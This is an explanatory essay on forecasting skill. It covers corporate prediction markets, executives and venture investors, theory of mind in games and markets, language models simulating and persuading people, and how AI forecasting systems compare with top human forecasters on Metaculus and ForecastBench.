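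Before that, Schwarz had tried to start a market at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. A vice-president there agreed that his forecasts would spread safety information across the company, but said that his own division was trying to restrict that information. Schwarz also offered to improve Google's forecasts of how many computers its data centres would need. Errors in these forecasts could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and most managers believed that a market would be more accurate. But they had little to gain personally from greater accuracy, and hundreds of people used the existing forecasts to settle other matters, such as which part of Google got scarce equipment. Managers may also want to be able to say that nobody could have foreseen a failure, which is harder if the odds were posted on the company's home page.

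Schwarz also blames himself for asking the wrong questions. In 2022, he ran a contest on Google's progress with language models. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's executives were much more surprised than the employees who worked on such models. The contest had asked when Google would add language models to Gmail, but executives needed to know when Microsoft would add them to Outlook. Forecasts about rivals also don't embarrass anyone inside the company. Schwarz now runs FutureSearch, so he has an interest in persuading companies that they need better forecasts, but his account is more believable because it is mostly about his own failures. As of August 2024, Google was still running his market.

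### Are chief executives exceptionally able?

If ability brought foresight, and foresight brought success in business, the people running the largest companies should be exceptionally able. Sweden is a good place to check this because its armed forces tested nearly all young men at about 18 for many years. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used data on the cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height of nearly all the men who went on to run Swedish companies. Non-cognitive ability covers traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

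The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on the three measures combined. In a group of a million men, 50,000 would score at least that well, and very few of them could ever run a large company. Chief executives differed most from people in other highly skilled jobs in their non-cognitive ability. A 2014 version of the paper, *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, adds that the executives of large companies were in the top 0.2% for pay, and that the three traits explained less than a quarter of the gap between their pay and everyone else's.

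Ability therefore seems to help people become chief executives, but other things matter more, which could include experience, ambition, contacts and luck. The most able people may also choose other careers. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many may not want the pressure and uncertainty of the job. That would weaken any argument about advanced AI that treats chief executives as examples of what great intelligence can achieve. The study measured who got the job and what they earned, but didn't test whether abler executives made better forecasts.

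### Executives or chance?

A more direct approach is to measure how much of a company's performance depends on who runs it. Researchers usually take the yearly profits of many companies, relative to their size, and divide the variation into parts associated with the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. They have often attributed between a tenth and a fifth of the variation to chief executives.

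Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of this was luck. Suppose a company's profits vary at random for 12 years, while three chief executives serve four years each and have no influence at all. Their averages will still differ, and the method will treat the differences as their doing. The share of the company's variation that it wrongly attributes to them is, on average,

(number of executives − 1) / (number of years − 1) = 2/11 ≈ 18%

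The published figures are shares of the variation across all companies, and chance differences between executives make up a smaller part of that variation. But the example shows that a figure of 10% or 20% means little without an estimate of how much of it chance would produce.

Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 using multilevel modelling, which estimates how much executives' average profits differ beyond what luck would cause. Suppose luck gives yearly profits a variance of 24, and we average the profits of each of many executives at similar companies over four years. Luck alone would give those averages a variance of 24/4 = 6. If their variance is actually 10, the remaining 4 is the executives' effect, which makes up 4/(4 + 24), or 14%, of the yearly variation. With real data, Quigley and Graffin found an effect much larger than chance would produce. Fitza answered that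 most of it was still due to chance.

The calculation above assumes that each year's luck is independent of the last. If luck came in two-year spells instead, perhaps because of a high oil price, four years would contain only two independent pieces of luck. Luck alone would then give the averages a variance of 24/2 = 12, more than the 10 observed, so there would be no sign that executives mattered. Boards also tend to replace executives after bad years. If those years were partly bad luck, profits will usually improve under any successor.

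Even if Quigley and Graffin are right, a large effect wouldn't show that executives have much foresight. A chief executive can raise profits by cutting waste or hiring better managers without predicting anything unusual.

### Venture investors and early luck

Foresight should matter more to venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies. Most of these companies fail or do poorly, so the firms depend on finding a few that become very valuable. Unlike most mutual fund managers, venture capital firms that do well seem to keep doing well. Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar found in 2005 that firms whose last fund did well tended to do well with the next one. Later research found that this pattern has held up better in venture capital than among funds that buy established companies.

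Repeated success is usually good evidence of skill, but an investor's early success may also attract better companies later. Suppose one new company in ten succeeds, and Lena invests at random in the companies that approach her. Her first few investments happen to do very well, and she becomes famous. The most promising founders, whose companies succeed 20% of the time, now come to her first. If they make up half of her later investments, her success rate will be 15%, and she will keep beating her rivals even though she still chooses at random.

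Founders do behave somewhat like this. In 2004, David Hsu found that founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from an investor with a strong reputation, and that these investors paid 10% to 14% less for startup shares.

In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (2020), Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson tested whether early luck could explain why some venture capital firms keep succeeding. For each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the firm's later investments went public at a rate up to 8% higher, although this advantage faded with time. Early success came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, and firms that had done this once were no better than others at doing it again. But after an early success, firms invested at later stages and alongside more partners, which suggests that they gained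 access to better deals.

This is strong evidence that access explains part of the persistence. It doesn't rule out skill, because an investor who can't predict which industry will boom may still be good at choosing between companies within it, or at helping them after investing. To measure judgement separately from access, researchers would have to show every investor the same companies.

### Ranking 30 new ventures

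In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) ran a forecasting tournament between people and language models. They chose 30 US technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards products that creators want to make. A language model wrote a summary of about 500 words of each project, leaving out its name and how much it had raised. The forecasters had to predict which projects would raise the most money.

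Nineteen language models judged all 435 possible pairs of 30 projects twice, once in each order, for 870 comparisons each. Each project's rank depended on how many comparisons it won. A group of 346 people with management experience judged the same pairs, three each, and their answers produced a single combined ranking. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera. Everyone finished between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before the researchers knew the final totals.

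The main score was the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. If *d* is the gap between a project's predicted and actual rank, and there are *n* projects and no ties, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The typical miss in the table below comes from this formula and is the square root of the average *d*².

| | Rank correlation | Typical miss | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money found |
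|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 12 places | 52% | Below 50% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 12 places | 50% | 19% |

The last column shows how much money a forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised. The managers did very well on this measure despite their poor ranking. But two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the actual top five's money, so the score depends mostly on whether a forecaster's top five included both.

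The best model's lead over the best investor fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Its score of 0.74 was the highest of 19, so it probably includes some luck. Csaszar and colleagues then tested only the models on 26 other projects. Scores were somewhat lower, and they correlated at about 0.54 with those from the first test. Given that correlation, the best model should keep roughly half of its lead over the average model, which scored 0.51 in the first test. It would then score about 0.63 on a similar set of projects, still higher than anyone in the study.

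However, the models may have needed only one simple fact to do this well. The eight projects that raised the most were all physical products, while most of the others were apps, websites or software. Ranking every physical product above every piece of software would alone have given a rank correlation of about 0.63. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, but anyone who knew Kickstarter well could have guessed that its users prefer gadgets to apps. The models' training data probably included a great deal about crowdfunding, and the managers may have known little about it. If so, the models' advantage came mainly from a base rate.

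The managers were not very strong competition either. They received $7.50 for about 15 minutes' work, with a small chance of a bonus, and most comparisons got only one or two answers, too few for individual errors to cancel. Three investors are also too few to represent their profession. Combining forecasts helped much less than it did in the IARPA tournament. Giving the best investor's ranking equal weight with the best model's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67, because the investor was a much weaker forecaster.

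### What raising money shows about a business

Kickstarter totals are convenient for an experiment because they are public, precise and available within weeks. They measure how many people like a product's description enough to pay for it in advance. That is evidence of demand, one of the things a company most needs to predict. But the forecasters didn't have to look far ahead. Every campaign had been running for at least two weeks, so the forecasters were partly estimating pledges that people had already made.

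A project can also attract a large total in pledges and still fail as a fundraiser, because Kickstarter collects the pledges only if the project reaches its goal. Only 11 of the 30 did. An app that rates products for animal welfare attracted $13,172 in pledges towards a goal of $25,000, so it would have received nothing. It still ranked above two projects in the tournament that raised slightly less but met their goals of $10,000.

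Funded projects still have to make the product for less than they charged, deliver it and find customers beyond their first supporters. In a 2015 survey of backers, Ethan Mollick found that about 9% of funded projects failed to deliver what they promised. Rivals may copy a successful gadget within months. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out competition and long-term changes in technology, and that companies' success often depends on how well they carry out their plans. An investor deciding whether to buy a stake in the vacuum-cleaner company would need to forecast all of this over several years, and the tournament doesn't show whether a language model could do that better than a person.

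## Predicting people by modelling their minds

To predict whether a rival will cut its prices, a company can look up how often similar companies have done so. It can also try to work out what the rival's managers want and believe. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Most children show it by the age of about five, when they realise that a girl who didn't see her brother move a sweet will look for it where it was before. Social intelligence also includes using these inferences, for example to persuade someone.

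Theory of mind is most useful when the other side is mistaken, as the Kremlin was about Ukraine in 2022.

### Two thirds of the average

Holmes and Moriarty could keep outguessing each other forever. A simple game shows how many steps of this reasoning real people take. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize.

If people picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess would be 33. But if everyone works that out, the average will be 33 and the best guess will be 22. Another step gives 15, and repeating the reasoning leads eventually to 0. Zero is the game's equilibrium because, if everyone else picks it, nobody gains by picking another number.

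Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of students play the game. Their average guess in the first round was about 36.7, which made the winning number about 24.5.

| Steps of reasoning | Guess | Distance from the winning number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25.5 |
| One | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| Two | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| Three | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 24.5 |

A player who followed the logic all the way to 0 would have done hardly better than one who picked 50 without thinking. To win, a player has to judge how far the others will reason and go one step further, so extra reasoning power helps only if it improves that judgement.

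The right judgement also depends on the other players. When the economist Richard Thaler ran the game in the Financial Times in 1997, the readers' average was 18.9 and the winning number was 13. Nagel's students played four rounds, and their guesses fell as they saw the earlier results, so a player who stuck with 24 would soon have started losing.

### Reading minds in a market

John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. If he was right, people who are good at judging what others think should be good at predicting prices.

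*Exploring the Nature of "Trader Intuition"* (Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts, 2010) tested this with recordings of an experimental market. Twenty people had traded a stock that would pay between 0 and 50 cents, or 25 cents on average. In some sessions, some of them were insiders who knew the payout to within 10 cents. An outsider who saw the price climb to 40 cents had to decide whether the buyers knew something.

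Bruguier and colleagues replayed the trading to 18 new people in a brain scanner. When there were insiders, price movements away from 25 cents produced a stronger response in a region that is also active when people work out each other's intentions. They found no such difference in regions associated with arithmetic or logic. This is suggestive, but most brain regions do several jobs, so activity in one of them can't prove what someone was thinking.

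They also asked 43 other people to predict whether the price of the next trade would be higher, lower or unchanged. Those who predicted best tended to score well on two tests of theory of mind. In one, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is feeling. In the other, they watch a film of moving triangles and a circle and predict where the shapes will go next, which is easier for people who imagine that the shapes have intentions. Scores on a mathematics quiz didn't predict success. But the link with the eye test was weak. The first analysis of the data gave a p-value of 0.048, which with 43 people corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3.

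Looking for intentions can also mislead a trader. For *In the Mind of the Market* (2013), De Martino, O'Doherty and colleagues gave 21 men $60 each to trade in replays of six earlier markets. Each share paid an average of 24 cents in each of 15 periods, so its value fell from $3.60 at the start to $1.44 by the tenth period. In three of the markets, the original traders had pushed the price far above this value. The men who overpaid most in those bubbles earned the least.

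During the bubbles, a brain region involved in thinking about other people became more active, especially in men who later scored well on the eye test. It also became more closely linked to a region that tracks value. De Martino and colleagues concluded that guessing at other traders' intentions inflated what the men thought their shares were worth. Their evidence is indirect. In one analysis, activity in the first region was unrelated to how much the men overpaid, but in another the two were strongly related. The men's orders also had no effect on the replayed prices, so the experiment can't show that guessing at traders' intentions causes bubbles or makes them bigger.

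A larger experiment suggests that theory of mind helps forecasters when market prices are already fairly accurate. In *Forecasting Skills in Experimental Markets*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2021) showed 125 people replays of 60 markets for an asset worth 50, 240 or 490, and asked for the probability of each value. Among those who could watch every offer to buy or sell as it arrived, people who did well on the moving-shapes test made smaller errors when prices were close to the true value. When prices were far off, they seemed to make larger errors than others, but this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.064).

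A likely explanation is that prices near the true value reflect what insiders know, so someone who looks for the intentions behind the trades will learn from them. When the trades are mostly noise, the same person will find meaning that isn't there. Across all the markets, theory of mind helped slightly. People with manipulative personalities did better when prices were far off, perhaps because they suspected other traders of misleading them. Practice made no detectable difference, even though Corgnet and colleagues told everyone the right answer after each forecast.

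### Acting out a conflict

Traders in a large market mostly can't see who they are dealing with. Theory of mind ought to help more in a strike or a border dispute, where a forecaster knows who the parties are and roughly what they want. J. Scott Armstrong and Kesten Green tested several ways of using it.

They wrote short descriptions of real but little-known or disguised conflicts and listed a few possible decisions for each. In one, artists had occupied a museum to demand government financial support. Others concerned a dispute between neighbouring countries over river water, nurses' pay, and a company takeover. Forecasters had to pick the decision the parties had actually made.

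In the role-playing version, which Green calls simulated interaction, each student took the part of someone in the conflict. The students met and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, and their decision served as the forecast. According to Knowledge at Wharton, in an early test on five conflicts, students using unaided judgement were right 27% of the time and 21 game theorists were right 28%. Forecasts from role-playing by 352 students were right 61% of the time, and role-playing improved accuracy in all five conflicts.

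The result reflected badly on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide. The choice of conflicts might have put the game theorists at a disadvantage, so Green's *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists preferred. The table combines its results for all eight conflicts with those of two related studies.

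| Method | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|
| Picking at random | About 28% |
| Game theorists | 31% |
| Students, unaided | 32% |
| Imagining the other side's view | 31% to 33% |
| Listing similar past cases | 46% |
| Role-playing | 62% |

The figures for imagining the other side's view come from *Role Thinking*, in which Green and Armstrong gave nine conflicts to 27 naval postgraduates and 103 students and asked them to think about how each party would see the situation. Their predictions of the parties' decisions were hardly better than guessing. Those decisions depended on several rounds of offers, threats and replies, which are very hard to work through in one's head.

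In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was and noted how it had ended. An administrator turned the ratings into a forecast. This method resembles using a base rate and needs no theory of mind, yet it did much better than imagining the other side's view. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time on the same eight conflicts.

The advantage of role-playing is large, but it has been tested on only a handful of conflicts. Green collected more than a hundred role-play forecasts, all about the same eight conflicts. Most of the evidence comes from Armstrong, Green and their collaborators, who already knew how each conflict had ended when they prepared the materials. They may have given hints without meaning to, although any hints in the descriptions did not help the unaided forecasters. The studies also gave game theorists only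 a short description of each conflict, and they might do better with time to find out what each party stood to gain or lose.

Role-playing has had successes outside the laboratory, but the examples are hand-picked. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong describes how senior American officers used it to test a plan to bomb North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail and would be worse than not bombing at all. The president chose limited bombing, and it failed. Nobody can tell how much weight to give this example without a list of all such exercises, including those whose predictions were wrong.

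### Bargaining by formula

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses equations instead of role players. Since the early 1980s, he has forecast political decisions for the CIA and for companies. Experts on the subject list everyone who could affect the decision. For each party, they estimate its position on a scale from 0 to 100, its influence, and its salience, which is how much it cares about this issue compared with others. A computer then calculates the forecast from these estimates.

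In this invented dispute over a steel tariff, 0 means no tariff and 100 means the highest tariff anyone wants. The calculation is a simplified form of the model he published in the 1980s and 1990s.

| Party | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade ministry | 10 | 60 | 0.50 | 30 |
| Finance ministry | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |
| President | 60 | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
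| Steelmakers | 100 | 50 | 0.80 | 40 |

The starting forecast is the weighted median, the position with no more than half of the total weight on either side of it. The total weight is 115, so the median is 60, the president's position.

The program then works out who would gain by putting pressure on whom. Suppose the steelmakers challenge the finance ministry. Each party backs the side whose position is closer to its own, with a force equal to its weight times the difference between the two distances. The steelmakers back themselves with 40 × 60 = 2,400. The others back the finance ministry with a total of 3,500, so the steelmakers would win an open fight with a probability of 2,400/5,900, or about 0.41. But the ministry may not bother to fight. If *s* is its salience and *p* is the steelmakers' chance in a fight, then

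chance that the steelmakers prevail = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *p*

which is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.41, or about 0.85. They will probably try it.

The program repeats this for every pair of parties. It also estimates how each party sees its own chances, which is where theory of mind enters the model, because a party that wrongly expects to lose may give in. Parties make each other offers, each accepts the one that requires it to move least, and the bargaining continues until nobody expects to gain from another round. If the finance ministry agrees to move to 80, the median and the forecast both rise from 60 to 80.

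The result can depend heavily on the experts' estimates. If they had put the trade ministry's salience at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the finance ministry's move would have left the forecast at 60.

Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who used a version of Bueno de Mesquita's model in the 1980s, later reported that its forecasts were right about 90% of the time. Supporters often cite this figure as a CIA finding, but Feder reported that the agency's ordinary analyses were right about as often. The model's forecasts were more specific, though, and Feder said they were exactly right twice as often. Since analysts supplied the estimates that went into the model, it may mainly have helped them to combine what they already knew.

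Outsiders have had trouble checking the claim, because many of the forecasts were confidential and Bueno de Mesquita kept his program's code private. In the best independent test of similar models, published in *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues compared several bargaining models on 162 disputed issues in European Union legislation. A simple average of the parties' positions, weighted by influence and salience, did at least as well as the more complicated models. In the tariff example, that average is 57. In 2011, Bueno de Mesquita reported that a newer model of his beat its rivals in most tests on the same data, but he was testing his own model on decisions whose outcomes were already known.

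The experts' estimates therefore seem to contain most of the useful information, and the model of how the parties reason about each other may add little.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models learn from vast amounts of text in which people argue, confess, bargain and explain themselves, so they could plausibly have learned how people think. Researchers have tested this by asking the models to predict the behaviour of groups, individuals and opponents in games.

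The results for groups are the most impressive. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with about 105,000 Americans. A typical experiment shows some people a message and measures how much it changes their answers. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as various kinds of American would, with and without the message. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. For unpublished experiments, which it couldn't have memorised, the correlation was 0.90. But the predicted effects were generally too large, and they were less accurate for a separate set of very large studies, some of which measured what people did instead of what they said.

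Predicting individuals is harder. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use the transcripts to predict each person's survey answers. Its predictions were right about 69% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81% of the time, so the model was 85% (69/81) as accurate as the people themselves. When the model had only each person's age, sex, race and politics, this ratio was 71%.

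In a less encouraging 2025 study, a team led by researchers at Columbia University built "digital twins" of people from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2. Detailed personal information helped the researchers tell people apart, but it didn't improve predictions of the group average much.

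The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If 70% of people give the same answer to a question, a model can match 70% of them by always giving that answer. It would then have no discrimination, just like a forecaster who always reports the base rate. Matching people this way does not raise a correlation, so the figure of 0.2 is a better guide to how well the twins captured the differences between people.

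Language models can also correctly identify what someone believes and still fail to predict what that person will do. In one story from a 2024 test by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always identified that the person in such stories didn't know about the problem. But when choosing which of two actions the person would take, such as paying or complaining, it was right only about half the time. Models that reasoned at length before answering did much better, so this weakness may already have shrunk.

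Games test whether a model can use what it infers about an opponent. In one game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 dollars and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets 20 dollars extra. People mostly ask for 17 to 19, which suggests one to three steps of reasoning. Yuan Gao and colleagues (2025) found that language models mostly asked for 19 or 20, and that nearly every method the team tried failed to reproduce the human pattern. A researcher who used the models to predict people would have underestimated how many steps ahead people reason.

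In the guessing game, the error was in the opposite direction. Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) found that most models guessed lower than people had in the classic experiments, although the models adjusted their guesses when told how sophisticated the other players were. The models also failed to identify that 0 can't lose in the two-player game, because the lower number always wins.

Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had language models play the same game against each other repeatedly. GPT-4 did well in games where pursuing its own interests was enough. But after an opponent defected once, it never cooperated again. It also failed to take turns in a game where each player preferred a different meeting place, even when its opponent alternated between the two. It did better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, so it had some theory of mind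 that it wasn't using.

The strongest result came from Meta's Cicero, a system built to model people explicitly. In 2022, it played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. It finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Cicero combined a language model with a program that predicted each opponent's moves, partly from records of human games. Earlier programs trained only by playing against themselves did badly with human partners, for much the same reason that guessing 0 loses the guessing game. A later study by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy and was worse than people at persuading and deceiving.

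Most of these experiments used models that are well out of date, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do. Researchers still face the problem of measuring whether a model can predict how individuals differ, rather than just what most people do.

### Persuasion

A forecaster who can change people's minds has less need to predict what they would otherwise have done. In a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result matters more, because people in an experiment may say they have changed their minds just to be agreeable.

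This success needn't mean that the AI understood each person well. In an earlier study, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The models that packed their messages with facts and evidence were the most persuasive, but also more likely to make false claims.

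Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in a study of 900 people who debated online with either a person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents only when it had basic information about the person it was debating, such as age and political leaning. The *Science* study was much larger, so its result deserves more weight. Patience and a huge store of relevant facts may be enough to make an AI persuasive, even if its theory of mind is mediocre.

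All of these people had agreed to take part and were willing to listen. A finance minister hears from advisers, lobbyists and opponents who all want to change the minister's mind, and many of them will soon have AI systems too.

### From one mind to many

Even a perfect understanding of every individual might not be enough to predict what a group will do. Suppose three ministers must choose between raising taxes, cutting spending and borrowing.

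| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Taxes | Cuts | Borrowing |
| Boris | Cuts | Borrowing | Taxes |
| Chen | Borrowing | Taxes | Cuts |

Among three ministers, a majority may prefer taxes to cuts, a majority cuts to borrowing, and a majority borrowing to taxes. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third option will win. A forecaster who knew exactly what each minister wanted would still need to know who decides the order of the votes. Bueno de Mesquita's model avoids this problem by placing everyone on a single scale, but some disputes can't be represented that way.

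Large organisations also do things that their leaders don't want. In 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted to keep his missiles in Cuba secret until they were ready. But the troops who built the sites did little to camouflage them and used the same layouts as in the Soviet Union, which American analysts recognised in aerial photographs. Someone who could read Khrushchev's mind but didn't know the army's habits would have expected the sites to be hidden.

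A small difference in one person can change how a whole crowd behaves. In an example the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave in 1978, 100 people are in a square. One will riot whatever happens, another will join in once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, and the others join one by one until all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead, the first person starts and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, and a survey of either would give the same picture of public anger.

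Music Lab's listeners likewise produced different hits in different worlds although they had similar tastes. Role-playing can capture some of these effects in a small group, because the players react to each other, but nobody can do this with a whole electorate. Language models could stand in for millions of voters. However, a useful simulation would have to accurately model how people influence each other, and surveys that people answer alone provide little evidence of that.

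## How AI forecasters work and how they compare with the best humans

The AI systems that do well in forecasting contests work much as a human forecaster does. They read the news, check how often similar things have happened and settle on a probability, but they can read far more and finish in minutes. Most don't simulate people. Most are built on general-purpose language models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. A program called a harness runs the model's searches, breaks the question into parts and repeats the forecast.

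### From a question to a number

In July 2026, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked first on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines its method. The system writes sub-questions and search queries, collects recent information and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

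Suppose a system of this kind has to forecast in July whether an airline that has just missed a bond payment will file for bankruptcy by the end of the year. It might break this into smaller questions, such as how much cash the airline has, when its next debts fall due, whether its lenders are negotiating, and how often airlines in this position go bankrupt within six months. It then searches for answers to each. AI's biggest advantage over people is in this search. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with the company Preseen, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another.

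Developers also tell the model how to think about what it has found. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs contests for people and bots, has its own bots write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be "no", and one way it could be "yes". It also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

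Suppose five models forecast whether an airline will go bankrupt within six months. Of 40 comparable airlines, 12 did, which gives a base rate of 30%, but this airline's lenders have just agreed to wait until January. The models forecast 15%, 20%, 22%, 25% and 60%. The model that forecast 60% mistook an old article about another airline for current news about this one. The average of the five forecasts is 28% and the median is 22%, so the mistake has little effect on a harness that uses the median.

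The last step is recalibration, which corrects errors that the system has tended to make in the past. The usual method, called Platt scaling, works on the odds, which are *f*/(1 − *f*) for a forecast *f*:

new odds = *k* × (old odds)ᵃ

The developer chooses *k* and *a* to fit questions that have already been settled. When *k* is 1, this is the formula the Good Judgment Project used to make its crowd forecasts more extreme. If the system's forecasts have been too close to 50% and *a* is 1.3, its forecast for the airline falls from 22% to 16%. Some developers also keep their bots' forecasts between, say, 2% and 98%, because one confident mistake can cancel out a season's gains in score.

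### What each step adds

In the first year of Metaculus's bot contests, the choice of language model mattered most. A bot that gave one of the strongest models some news and a single set of instructions could finish in the top five. By autumn 2025 nearly every entrant was using a strong model, and the harness began to matter too. The best five bots with elaborate harnesses beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points a question, on a scale where 0 is the average entrant. New models were improving the plain bots by about 0.9 points a month, so a good harness seemed to help about as much as nine months of progress in the models. This is probably an overestimate, since those five bots did well partly by luck.

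After that contest, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. The table combines some of their answers with results from experiments.

| Step | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Searching for news | Without search, *AIA Forecaster*'s Brier score was 3.6 times as high |
| Using several sources | Prize winners used 1.75 on average, the others 1.00 |
| Calculating base rates carefully | 40% of the top 15 winners did it, compared with 7% of the bottom half |
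| Combining several forecasts | 86% of winners did it |
| Letting the model reason for longer | It improved the score in all eight pairs of bots tested |
| Recalibrating | It lowered bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions |

The evidence is strongest for search, longer reasoning and recalibration, because each was tested by comparing the same system or forecasts with and without it. Longer reasoning won all eight of its comparisons. If it made no difference, that would happen once in 256 tries, but this somewhat overstates the evidence because the bots all answered the same questions. The gain from recalibration is larger than it looks, given that the best plain model on ForecastBench trailed the superforecasters by only 0.02 in October 2025.

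The survey answers are weaker evidence, because developers who calculate base rates carefully are probably careful about other things too. The survey also compared dozens of habits with the scores of only 39 people, so a few habits will seem to matter by chance. Some choices don't matter much. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave the same model eleven different search set-ups, and none was clearly the best.

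### Bots against Pro Forecasters

The fairest comparison between AI and top human forecasters is FutureEval, a series of contests in which Metaculus pits bots against its Pro Forecasters, paid forecasters chosen for their strong records on the platform. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of them, chosen at random within some scheduling constraints. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so any luck that helped a bot get selected didn't also raise the team's score against the Pros.

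The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it and see each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing what the Pros had said. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, and the bots' score on a question was

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

If the Pros gave the actual outcome a 60% chance and the bots gave it 50%, the bots would score −18.

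| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The bots would score −0.26 if they gave 59.8% to outcomes that the Pros gave 60%. In mid-2025, the gap was equivalent to 49% against 60%. The p-value for the summer 2026 gap is 0.935, so luck could easily explain it.

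This doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which was used to calculate the last interval in the table. The result is compatible with a true lead of 5 points for either side but not with a 20-point lead for the Pros, so the bots have clearly improved since mid-2025.

The best individual Pros may still be better than any single bot. Wilson reports that Pros took the top four places in a combined ranking of individuals, and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. With 274 bots and only ten Pros, luck should have put more bots than Pros at the top. But if the spring rules still applied, each Pro's score benefited from discussion with the others. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, because averaging cancels errors only when the weaker members don't make too many of the same ones. A team of all 274 scored −12.08.

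### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems took first, second and fifth places among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup season that ended on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. It was the first time an AI had won the tournament, which is open to anyone and has about fifty questions a season. That season's questions included the price of crude oil and whether a US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

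The Cup is a less exact test than FutureEval. The best human forecasters don't necessarily enter, and entrants earn more points the longer their forecasts are close to the truth, so a bot that checks the news day and night has an advantage over a person who can't. Constant updating is useful to anyone who needs a current forecast, but it isn't better judgement. Many human entrants also answer only a few questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots ranked 33rd against all 1,130 people, but also 33rd against just the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches.

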